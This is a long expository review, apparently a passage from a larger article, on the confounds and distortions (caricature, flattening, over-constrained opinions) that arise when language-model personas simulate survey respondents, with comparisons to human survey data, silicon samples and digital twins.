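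GPT-5.2 identified Black users as Black 99% of the time when given an explicit label, between 9% and 36% of the time when given first names, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time when given earlier conversations. A study that uses names and finds no racial difference may therefore have used names from which the model usually did not infer race. The type of signal also affected the answers more than the user's group did. Shifts in the answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same type of signal, while shifts for one racial group correlated at only 0.66 across different types. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

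Dialect adds another confound because it changes the wording of the request itself. OLMo-2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers to that dialect and to standard English differed more than the other two models' answers did. It seems to have responded to the form of the sentences rather than to an inferred race.

An explicit label has the opposite weakness of being too easy to notice. "You are a Republican. How strong is this study of gun control?" gives the model one fact about the person, and the obvious reason to include that fact is to affect the answer. Psychologists have a similar worry about human participants, who may guess a study's hypothesis and act to confirm it. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found significant group differences in 20 of 24 comparisons when users stated their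 age, gender or race in their own message, and in 1 of 24 when the system prompt supplied a name. They suggest that models treat an explicit mention as a request for a tailored answer, even when it is irrelevant to the question. That is plausible, but the two conditions also put the information in different places, which Weeber and colleagues think matters too.

The researchers in these studies did not ask the models what they thought the experiment was about. A more direct test would put the party label among a dozen other facts, ask the model in a separate run to guess the hypothesis, and check whether the persona effect is larger in cases where the guess is right.

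Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the randomization instead of concealing it. When they told models that the price was drawn at random and gave the range, predictions improved in every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. In GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the purchase rate fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still large. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so the disclosure may not explain all of the improvement. Disclosure could also backfire with partisan personas, because telling a model that party varies at random between prompts reveals which difference the researcher is looking for.

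Backstories and interview transcripts supply many facts at once and make any single one less conspicuous. In their review of earlier work, Zhou and colleagues report that backstories helped models match the spread of a group's answers and that interviews helped them simulate individuals. A transcript from a real person also contains a combination of traits that exists in somebody, which the mock interviews that Lutz and colleagues tested may not. But the transcripts of a Republican and a Democrat will also differ in vocabulary, job, family and many other ways, so comparing them isolates the effect of party no better than comparing personas that name only a few traits.

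### Filling the gaps with a longer profile

The obvious fix is to state the missing traits, but experiments give only mixed support to the idea that more attributes make a simulation more faithful. According to *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), people who build personas commonly assume this, and one framework draws on hundreds of attributes.

Gui and Toubia added traits step by step and compared the simulated purchases with those of a panel of real consumers. With 14 demographic traits, the average error was 22.5 percentage points. Adding a measure of how easily each person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. Adding 15 more traits, including risk aversion, numeracy and five personality scores, raised it to 19.3. They added the traits in only one order, so it is hard to say whether the error rose because of the number of traits or because of a few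 particular ones. The order of facts in a profile can also change answers.

Their explanation is that a stated trait becomes too prominent. When they fixed the price of a rival cola at $8.26, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise, though real shoppers often don't know the rival's price. Mentioning gun ownership in a profile just before a question about gun research could make that trait too prominent in the same way.

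The relevance of a persona's details seems to matter more than the persona's length. Lin and colleagues began with age and sex and added traits in small batches. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the simulated populations in the two conditions less alike in several models. Adding religion or answers to questions written for the topic often made them more alike. In a test of how people revise their beliefs, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that removing demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on accuracy.

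Some traits are also hard to hold constant. Ren and colleagues told five open models that the user had no colour preference, then varied the user's appetite for risk. In other scenarios, they said the user had no sound preference and varied the user's patience. The supposedly unrelated choice of colour or sound still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. With detailed backstories, the figure was 41% to 71%. Stating a definite preference, such as a liking for muted colours, reduced it to at most 4%, but in some models this also made the user more cautious, which weakened the effect under study.

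Asking the model whether it has understood the profile is a poor safeguard. In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues gave two investment funds coloured brochures and stated that the colours were random. On average, risk-loving personas chose the riskier fund 95 points more often than cautious ones when its brochure was vivid, but 69.5 points more often when it was muted. Two of the models with large gaps had correctly reported, at least 97% of the time, that the user was indifferent to colour.

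### Profiles written by a model, and people who hardly exist

A model can write the longer profile with little effort, but the details it adds can shift the results. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six models, at four levels of detail. The more of the profile a model had written, the further simulated opinion moved to the left. With one type of persona, a simulation of the 2024 presidential election gave the Democrats every state, although Donald Trump won the actual election. The invented details also tended to be positive. A model that fills gaps in advance has the same associations as one that fills them while answering, and once the details are written down, the next model treats them as facts about the respondent.

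Choosing traits from census figures avoids the model's defaults. But if a program draws each trait separately from population totals, it can create an implausible person, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance.

Matching the two partisan personas on everything except party can make one of them unusual. Suppose a researcher describes both as rural, evangelical gun owners without a degree, and each of these four traits fits one Democrat in five. If the traits were independent, 0.2⁴ of Democrats, or 16 in 10,000, would have all four. Real traits cluster, so the true share would be higher, but the study would still rely on an unusual Democrat, and the model's training data probably contains little text by such people. Choosing four typically Democratic traits would make the Republican unusual instead, and leaving the traits out would let the model fill them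 in.

The least bad option may be to take whole profiles from real survey respondents, although richer profiles can make simulated people more alike. The researcher can then compare Republicans and Democrats who share a region, a religion and a level of schooling, as an analyst of human survey data would. As in human data, a trait missing from the profiles can still account for any difference between the two groups, but with simulated people the model has also had to fill in that trait.

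## Exaggerated and uniform portrayals of social groups

Profiles from real respondents give a simulation a realistic mix of people, but the model can still portray those people inaccurately. It can make Republicans and Democrats differ more than they do in life (caricature) or make Republicans too much like one another (flattening). Either error can occur without the other, and either can lead a persona study to report more bias than a survey of people would.

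Suppose respondents rate the gun study as weak (1), mixed (2) or strong (3). The shares below are invented.

| Respondents | Democrats: weak / mixed / strong (%) | Republicans: weak / mixed / strong (%) | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within each party | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20 / 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Caricature only | 16 / 28 / 56 | 56 / 28 / 16 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
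| Flattening only | 0 / 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 / 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0 / 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 1.63 |

Caricature doubles the gap between the parties' averages. Flattening leaves the averages unchanged but nearly doubles the figure in the last column, which researchers often report to compare effects across studies. Flattening also makes the gap easier to detect. With 25 respondents from each party, the real gap would just miss statistical significance (t ≈ 1.9), while the flattened one would be clearly significant (t ≈ 3.5).

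Flattening can also change the gap between parties on a yes-or-no question. If a model gives every respondent their party's majority answer, the gap becomes 100 percentage points when the majorities differ and zero when they agree. A temperature near 0 can have the same effect.

### How CoMPosT measures caricature in text

Free text can't be compared by the share of responses that give each answer, so Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed a score for it in *CoMPosT*. They had GPT-4 write online forum comments as 15 personas, which varied in race, gender, age or political ideology and included a neutral "person". Each of the 30 topic pairs had a general topic, such as cars, and a specific one, such as overcoming a fear of driving. GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic.

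The method starts with two reference sets, one of comments on the topic by the neutral person and one of comments by the persona with no topic given. The researchers then train a classifier to distinguish the persona's comments on the topic from the neutral person's. If the classifier does no better than chance, the persona has made no recognisable difference to the comments, so there is no caricature to measure.

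If the classifier succeeds, the remaining step is to measure exaggeration. The researchers find the words that are significantly more common in one reference set than in the other and convert each word, in context, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the average for the topic words from the average for the persona words gives a direction that runs from "about the topic" to "about the persona". Cosine similarity measures how closely a comment's embedding points that way. The final score is

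(c − c_topic) / (c_persona − c_topic)

where c is the average similarity for the comments under test, c_topic the average for the neutral person's comments and c_persona the average for the persona's comments without a topic. At 0, a conservative's comments on health read like anyone's comments on health. At 1, they read like what the model writes for a conservative who has nothing in particular to discuss.

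The classifier could recognise every persona. In the forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average exaggeration scores. General topics scored higher than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics higher than controversial ones, with the widest difference for the conservative and liberal personas. This complicates a crossed design, which relies on neutral topics as a comparison. A partisan persona may give an overly political answer to a question about skin cream, although a specific question about a particular study should reduce the risk.

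Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 only with itself, so their score does not show whether real conservatives write that way. It also misses some stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, even though GPT-4, when given no topic, had her praise a new vacuum cleaner. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Rajtmajer and Wilson compared 1,512 personas from three somewhat later models with text by human authors. The models emphasized race more and used more culturally coded language.

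### Portrayals that resemble outsiders' views

A model might exaggerate its portrayal of a group because it has learned about the group mainly from outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this with 3,200 human participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members of each group answered for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, from Llama-2 to GPT-4, gave 100 answers per identity, and the researchers used six measures of similarity to check whether these were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders'.

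One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity, and the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 for White personas, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models were closer to the outsiders in 32 for non-binary personas, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White personas. These counts contain less independent evidence than they seem to, because the six measures score the same texts. The effect disappeared when the models judged whether a message was toxic.

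Some answers are easy to distinguish from those of real group members. For example, when a model was asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, its answer expressed regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances" of the US-Mexican border.

The researchers think this happens because online text seldom identifies its author. White Americans rarely mention being White, so text that mentions it often comes from other people. Consistent with this explanation, using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of explicit labels usually brought the models' portrayals of Black men and women closer to those groups' own answers, though not for Black men in Llama-2.

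The 16 identities did not include partisans, but the explanation could well apply to them, since Republicans can argue for gun rights at length without writing "as a Republican", while their opponents use the label freely. Researchers could check by asking Democrats to answer as Republicans, then comparing the model's answers as a Republican with these imitations and with real Republicans' answers.

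The same experiment found flattening in nearly every comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories in 100 responses. People sorted their own free-text answers into the categories, whereas GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers, so some of that uniformity could come from coarse classification. But the models' wording and meaning also varied less than people's did.

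### Opinions that fit together too neatly

A simulation can also exaggerate how well one opinion predicts another. Many people want both lower taxes and stricter gun laws, or oppose both. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 attitude questions. They estimated the correlation between every pair of questions, using a method for ordered answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

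They then measured how strongly the answers correlate with one another, which political scientists call constraint. One measure is the share of all variation that a single underlying dimension, such as left to right, can explain. For three questions, that share is 47% if every pair correlates at 0.2 and 80% if every pair correlates at 0.7. The other measure, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the correlation table, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and falls towards 0 as the answers become predictable from one another. In the same two cases, the determinant is about 0.90 and 0.22.

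The personas' opinions were substantially more constrained than people's. They varied too much along the main dimension and lacked secondary patterns found in people. Holding demographic traits constant reduced the constraint far more in models than in people. This suggests that the models' opinions correlate largely because they follow from the same few traits in the prompt, while people who share those traits still have their own belief systems.

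*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual answers. After removing overall shifts in each question's level, it compared answers with the average expected for the respondent's profile. Real people's answers correlated with that average at 0.44, GPT-5-mini's at 0.55 and Gemini's at 0.59, so the simulated respondents were more typical of their profiles than the real people were. The models' answers correlated with those of the individuals they simulated at only 0.26 and 0.28.

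In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), simulated participants' preferences had between 0.4% and 10.5% of the variance of real people's in the main comparisons, yet models could still reproduce the prominent political divisions. A researcher who checked only whether left and right came out on the correct sides would miss this flattening.

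### Gaps too wide on one topic and too narrow on another

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) gives reason to doubt that researchers could correct for exaggerated group differences by shrinking every gap by a fixed amount. The study gave three leading models personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and compared their answers with those in ten recent surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered seven areas, including health, crime and politics.

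Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. This is a low bar, and a model can fall short of it by exaggerating the differences between groups or by understating them. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. Using the 50% average for both would be wrong by 5 points each. A model that answers 75% and 35% exaggerates the gap and is wrong by 20 and 10 points. A model that answers 65% and 63% nearly erases the gap and is wrong by 10 and 18 points.

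Ratto found that models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in reported access to services and other lived experience, and on others they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Two models could distort the same group in different ways on the same question. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also reports exaggerated gaps between demographic groups. Ratto's traits did not include party, but Shor and colleagues found that models rely heavily on party labels.

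*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) reports a small test in which persona prompts produced a gender gap where none was expected. Nine models, answering as men and as women, rated how much harm various claims might do to particular groups. Some of the claims were harmless, such as that a circle is round, and men and women had no reason to rate them differently. One version of GPT-3.5 nevertheless rated these claims 0.72 points higher as a woman than as a man. On claims about abortion, where the researchers expected a difference, its gap was 2.37 points, while GPT-4's was 0.07 and not statistically significant. None of the nine models met both expectations, which were a gap on the abortion claims and no gap on the harmless ones.

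The researchers also asked for the average person's opinion, which should lie between the men's and the women's. It did so for at least 80% of claims in only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. Anyone running a partisan study can make the same check without collecting human data.

### Richer profiles and less diversity

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that simulated people became less distinct as their personas gained detail. It began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. At each stage, it averaged the model's internal activations over a set of answers and measured the distance between personas. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to less than 6 for the richest. The paper calls this persona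 manifold collapse, and reports that neither longer prompts nor superficial rewording fully explains it.

Comparisons with people make it less likely that the personas moved closer together because they became more lifelike. The distances between personas can't rule this out alone, because they have no human equivalent. If the simplest personas were caricatures, the distances should shrink as the personas become more realistic. But real groups that disagreed strongly did not tend to disagree in the simulation, and for GPT-4o's ratings of websites the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was −0.37. In marketing tasks, personas with only an age and a gender predicted behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts.

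The kind of detail matters, though. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) states its finding in its title, and self-reports, unlike marketing profiles, come from real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave each simulated respondent lasting dispositions, defined relative to what is usual for their party. Its error in the correlations between answers fell from 2.51 with demographic personas to 1.65 in Qwen and 1.70 in Gemma. Filler details such as hobbies and routines gave 2.10, so some of the improvement may come just from making respondents differ.

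In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) object to fixed profiles of any length because people behave differently in different situations. They prove, under two assumptions, that fixed personas cannot reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to that population and its circumstances. This matters more for a simulated community, where the same person argues with a neighbour and then goes to work, than for a single survey question.

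### Where the distortions may come from

The training text may cause some of this exaggeration and uniformity. Besides coming from outsiders, text that mentions a party may come disproportionately from people with strong and consistent views, since someone with mild opinions on gun research has little reason to post about it. If so, even a model that reproduced this text faithfully would portray partisans as more extreme and more alike than they are.

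Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, think that biased text is not the whole explanation. They asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models about abortion and unauthorised immigration, compared the answers with the 2020 American National Election Studies, and found that minority opinions within groups were severely underrepresented. They suggest that training rewards a model for matching the user's opinion, which it doesn't know. If a share p of a group holds one of two opinions and the model gives that opinion with probability q, the chance of a match is

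qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This rises with q whenever p is above one half, so the best policy is to always give the majority opinion. With a 60-40 split, this policy matches 60% of people, while answering in the true proportions matches only 52%.

The proof is correct, but it does not describe the first stage of training. In that stage, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. With the same 60-40 split, the average penalty is 0.67 for a model that assigns the majority answer a probability of 60% and 1.85 for one that assigns it 99%. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also attribute flattening to this kind of penalty, and the same objection applies to their explanation.

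The argument fits post-training better, because developers reward whole replies at that stage and a typical reply may be the safest. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also suspect post-training, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially uniform answers in their experiment. Always picking the most likely token would make answers even more uniform, but it can't explain the result of Li and colleagues, who measured the models' answer probabilities directly.

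### Whether sampling or calibration can fix the problem

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried to make GPT-4's answers more varied by raising the temperature. At 1.4, the model matched people in the variety of its words, but only because it had begun to write nonsense, and its answers were still less diverse than people's on the three other measures.

On a multiple-choice question, a higher temperature moves the shares of the answers closer to an even split. For the personas that call the study strong 60% and 30% of the time, doubling the temperature halves the log odds and changes these shares to about 55% and 40%. The resulting 15-point gap is close to the 16-point gap between real Democrats (60%) and real Republicans (44%) in the earlier invented survey, but both shares are about 4 or 5 points too low. The same setting would also shrink a gap that was already too narrow.

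Making a model's answers more random does not reproduce the variety of human answers either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that a model whose answers are close to random once label bias is removed seems to agree best with whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes.

A better approach is to ask the model for the group's whole distribution of answers instead of one typical reply. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) argues that this could make a model less prone to stereotypes. It should also help with flattening that comes from how researchers collect answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026) notes that drawing one answer per simulated respondent can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. But a model can give a full distribution for Republicans and still place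 it too far from the Democrats'. The researcher would also be studying the model's forecast of Republican opinion instead of how it answers as a Republican.

Calibration means adjusting the simulated answers to fit human data. If people have already answered the same question, calibration can correct the shares, but the researcher then needs the simulation much less. For a new question, the correction has to come from other questions, and Ratto's results suggest that it could easily go in the wrong direction. If a researcher halved all differences between groups because models had exaggerated them on crime, the results would get worse on a topic where the models had understated them.

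Even when a model matches the share of a group that gives each answer, it may not match how the answers are correlated. If half of Republicans support one gun law and half support another, the supporters may be the same people or entirely different people. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues therefore recommend checking patterns of correlation as well as the shares. Neumann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human answers and adding human examples to the prompt both generally brought group differences closer to expectations, but neither did much to keep the average opinion between the men's and the women's.

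### When a partisan gap is the model's picture of partisans

If human data exist, a study of bias can prevent flattening from inflating the effect by dividing the simulated gap by the standard deviation among real people rather than among personas. In the table above, this brings the flattened simulation's effect from 1.00 back to 0.53. The caricatured simulation's effect stays at 1.07 because the gap itself is exaggerated.

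The gap between Republican and Democratic personas needs to be compared with the gap between real partisans. If the personas differ by 30 points and real Republicans and Democrats differ by 16, the extra 14 points may show only that the model exaggerates the difference between partisans. They are not evidence about Republicans, and they don't show that the model reasoned badly from the study it was given.

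The researcher can measure the model's predictions about partisans separately by asking it, with no persona, what percentage of each party would call the study strong. Suppose it predicts 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans, and the personas call the study strong at those same rates. The model's predictions about partisans can then explain the personas' answers without distorted reasoning. If it predicts 44% of Republicans but the Republican persona calls the study strong only 30% of the time, playing the role has changed something, and a task with a right answer could help identify what.

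## How synthetic survey samples compare with human surveys

Researchers need answers from real Republicans and Democrats to tell whether the gap between Republican and Democratic personas is too wide. Studies of silicon samples offer many such comparisons, because researchers can base each simulated respondent on a real person who has answered the same questions. Some of these studies report close agreement with human answers and others report very little, partly because they define a match differently.

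### How researchers build a silicon sample

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, a model from 2020. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies and turned each person's answers into a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"). To predict votes, they included race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether the person discussed politics. For 2012 and 2016, they added the person's state and feelings about the American flag. They ended the prompt with "In [year], I voted for" and recorded the probability of each candidate's name. They counted a Republican vote if the Republican's name had a probability above 50%.

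They drew the backstories from a survey because the people who write online text are not a cross-section of voters. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the estimated vote share is

P(V) = Σ P_model(V | B) × P_survey(B)

where the sum runs over all the backstories. The survey supplies the second factor, the mix of people. The first factor, how a given kind of person votes, still comes from the model, and the method does nothing to correct it.

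The overall vote shares were fairly close. Mitt Romney's share in 2012 was 39.1% in GPT-3's simulated votes and 40.4% among the human respondents. Donald Trump's was 43.2% in the simulation and 47.7% among the respondents in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020. The table shows how often the simulated vote matched the vote of the person it was based on. The figures in brackets are tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two yes-or-no answers are associated, on a scale from −1 to 1.

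| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% (0.90) | 87% (0.92) | 89% (0.94) |
| Strong partisans | 97% (0.99) | 97% (1.00) | 97% (1.00) |
| Independents | 59% (0.31) | 62% (0.41) | 53% (0.02) |

Partisans' votes were easy to predict because their backstories stated their party. Anyone who read that a respondent was a strong Republican could guess the vote with very few mistakes. When the backstory named no party, GPT-3 did little better in 2020 than a coin toss, though Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. The high figures for the whole sample therefore depend heavily on how many respondents had a party, and they are weak evidence that the model had learned anything subtler about how people vote.

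### The four criteria of algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues tested for algorithmic fidelity, which they define as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those within a range of human groups. A model with this property would have many biases rather than one, and the right backstory would elicit the bias of a given group.

"Out of One, Many" sets four criteria for synthetic survey samples. The model's answers should be indistinguishable from human ones, let readers infer the respondent's background, follow naturally from the backstory in the prompt, and show the same relationships between traits, ideas and behaviour as human data.

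To test the first two criteria, the researchers used an earlier survey by Rothschild and colleagues, in which people listed four words to describe each party. They had GPT-3 write lists from the same respondents' backstories, then hired 2,873 people to judge both sets. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance. The vote predictions provided evidence for the third criterion and some of the evidence for the fourth.

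In a stricter test of the fourth criterion, GPT-3 received a person's answers to 11 survey questions and predicted the twelfth. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of questions was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that the strength of association differed by an average of −0.026 between the simulated and human data. Positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, but a plot of the individual pairs also showed a close match for most of them.

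Argyle and colleagues set no passing threshold for any criterion. They recommend looking for repeated support across data sets, measures and groups, and establishing fidelity separately for each topic. This advice is sensible, but it leaves researchers a lot of room to call a sample faithful based on whichever comparison came out well.

### When errors in subgroups cancel

A silicon sample can match people in the overall share that gives each answer, in the shares within subgroups, in the correlations between answers, in the spread of answers, or in what each individual says. A match at one of these levels guarantees little at the others. Suppose that half the respondents are Democrats and half are Republicans, and that these invented percentages call the gun study strong:

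| Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 44 | 52 | 16 |
| Simulation that exaggerates | 74 | 30 | 52 | 44 |
| Simulation that levels | 52 | 52 | 52 | 0 |

Both simulations reproduce the total exactly. In the first, the Democrats are 14 points too high and the Republicans 14 points too low, so a researcher would report a partisan gap nearly three times as wide as the true one. In the second, the Democrats are 8 points too low and the Republicans 8 points too high, so the gap disappears.

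A simulation can reproduce the share of each subgroup that gives an answer and still get many individuals' answers wrong. If 60% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans call the study strong, a simulation that reproduces those shares but picks the people at random within each party would match only about half of the individuals.

But individual agreement can be high because nearly everyone in a group votes the same way, which makes a constant guess almost always right. Among Black respondents in 2012, GPT-3's votes matched respondents' votes 97% of the time in Argyle and colleagues' data, yet the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the whole sample.

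Errors that cancel out across subgroups occur in real data. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated answers to common political questions came within four percentage points of the human totals. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in such findings. Small subgroups are also noisy in human surveys. With 40 respondents, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so sampling error may explain part of a 30-point difference.

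Sampling noise is less likely to explain errors across whole parties. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error was 6.6 points overall but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model pulled every group towards an even split, much like the levelling simulation in the table. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

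The Pew Research Center found the opposite pattern in September 2026. Its synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also made some answers look nearly universal. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) adds that the samples estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Shor and colleagues also found larger errors for Republicans, using older models.

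### Demographic profiles against a no-persona baseline

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about silicon samples. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo demographic and political profiles and asked how it felt towards various social and political groups. They ran regressions on the human and synthetic answers. A coefficient might show, for example, how much more coolly Republicans feel towards a group than otherwise similar Democrats do. According to a summary in *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the coefficients from the synthetic answers were wrong, some had the wrong sign, and the results were not reproducible.

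That model is long out of date, but the choice of test still matters. A study of partisan personas reports a difference between groups, which is what a regression coefficient measures. An accurate total is weak evidence that this difference is also accurate.

A model may do fairly well with no persona, so comparing synthetic answers with human ones also doesn't show what the persona contributed. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this contribution by having two small open models answer questions with and without a person's profile. It used 31 questions and about 2,600 Americans from the World Values Survey. The profiles gave gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

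Llama-2-13B chose the survey respondent's real answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. Qwen3-4B did so 39.1% of the time without a persona and 39.8% with one. Random guessing would be right 27.3% of the time. Neither change was statistically significant, and a second score that gave credit for near misses showed no improvement either.

The persona affected groups differently, which the averages don't show. With it, Llama's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for those on medium incomes, narrowing the gap from 3.2 percentage points to 0.1. The sample as a whole did not become more accurate, though some would call the smaller gap fairer. The largest changes tended to occur in tiny groups, where chance has a large effect, and on a small number of questions.

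Profiles could still be useful, since both models are weak by current standards and the profiles left out party and ideology, which probably contributed most to the accuracy of Argyle and colleagues' vote predictions. But the result shows why a study needs a no-persona baseline. Without one, a reader would see only that Llama with a persona beat random guessing by nine points, and could credit the persona with a success that the model achieved without it.

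Demographic personas may make a forecast worse. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a study in which researchers surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics, then tried to reproduce the results with a language model. Simulating individuals from demographic profiles produced three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model for the distribution directly. Prolific, like Verasight, supplies human respondents.

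### Digital twins built from hundreds of answers

Critics could object that eight facts are too few to simulate a person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, or simulations of particular people. Each twin's prompt contained one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, with 1,784 of the same people in total, and had GPT-4.1 answer as their twins.

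The table gives two scores. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the simulated one, divided by the range of the scale. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Correlation measures how well the simulation captures which people answer higher or lower than others.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
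|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Compared with the demographic facts, the extra answers improved the correlation but had no significant effect on accuracy. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

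On average, the twins' mean answer differed from the people's by 0.35 human standard deviations. The method simulated more than a thousand people, but the researchers estimate that asking about ten real people would give a similarly accurate mean.

They group the errors into five distortions. The first is that the twins were not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model with no persona (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still (0.132) to those of the demographic personas, which were based on 14 facts, so adding hundreds of personal answers had changed the model's output only slightly.

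The third distortion is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Correlations were also lower on political questions than on others, so the method is poorly suited to predicting how committed partisans answer partisan questions.

The fourth is that the twins' answers leaned toward particular views. Compared with the people, the twins were more trusting of others and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, but also more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. The researchers call these views "pro-human" and "pro-technology". A single left-right scale would miss part of this pattern.

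The last is hyper-rationality. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to display perfect knowledge, unlike the people. They also failed to show the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the one in the middle. The twins knew more than the people even though the prompts included each person's results on 11 measures of cognitive ability. This suggests that models do not automatically imitate incompetence, even when a profile gives good evidence of it. A blunt description such as "a person who is bad at statistics" might work differently.

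Newer models did not remove the problem in this study. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models and settings, and the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.

### Simulations built from interviews

The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. Claude Opus 5.5 imitated each person using demographic facts, the interview, the survey answers, or both of the last two. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with other survey questions.

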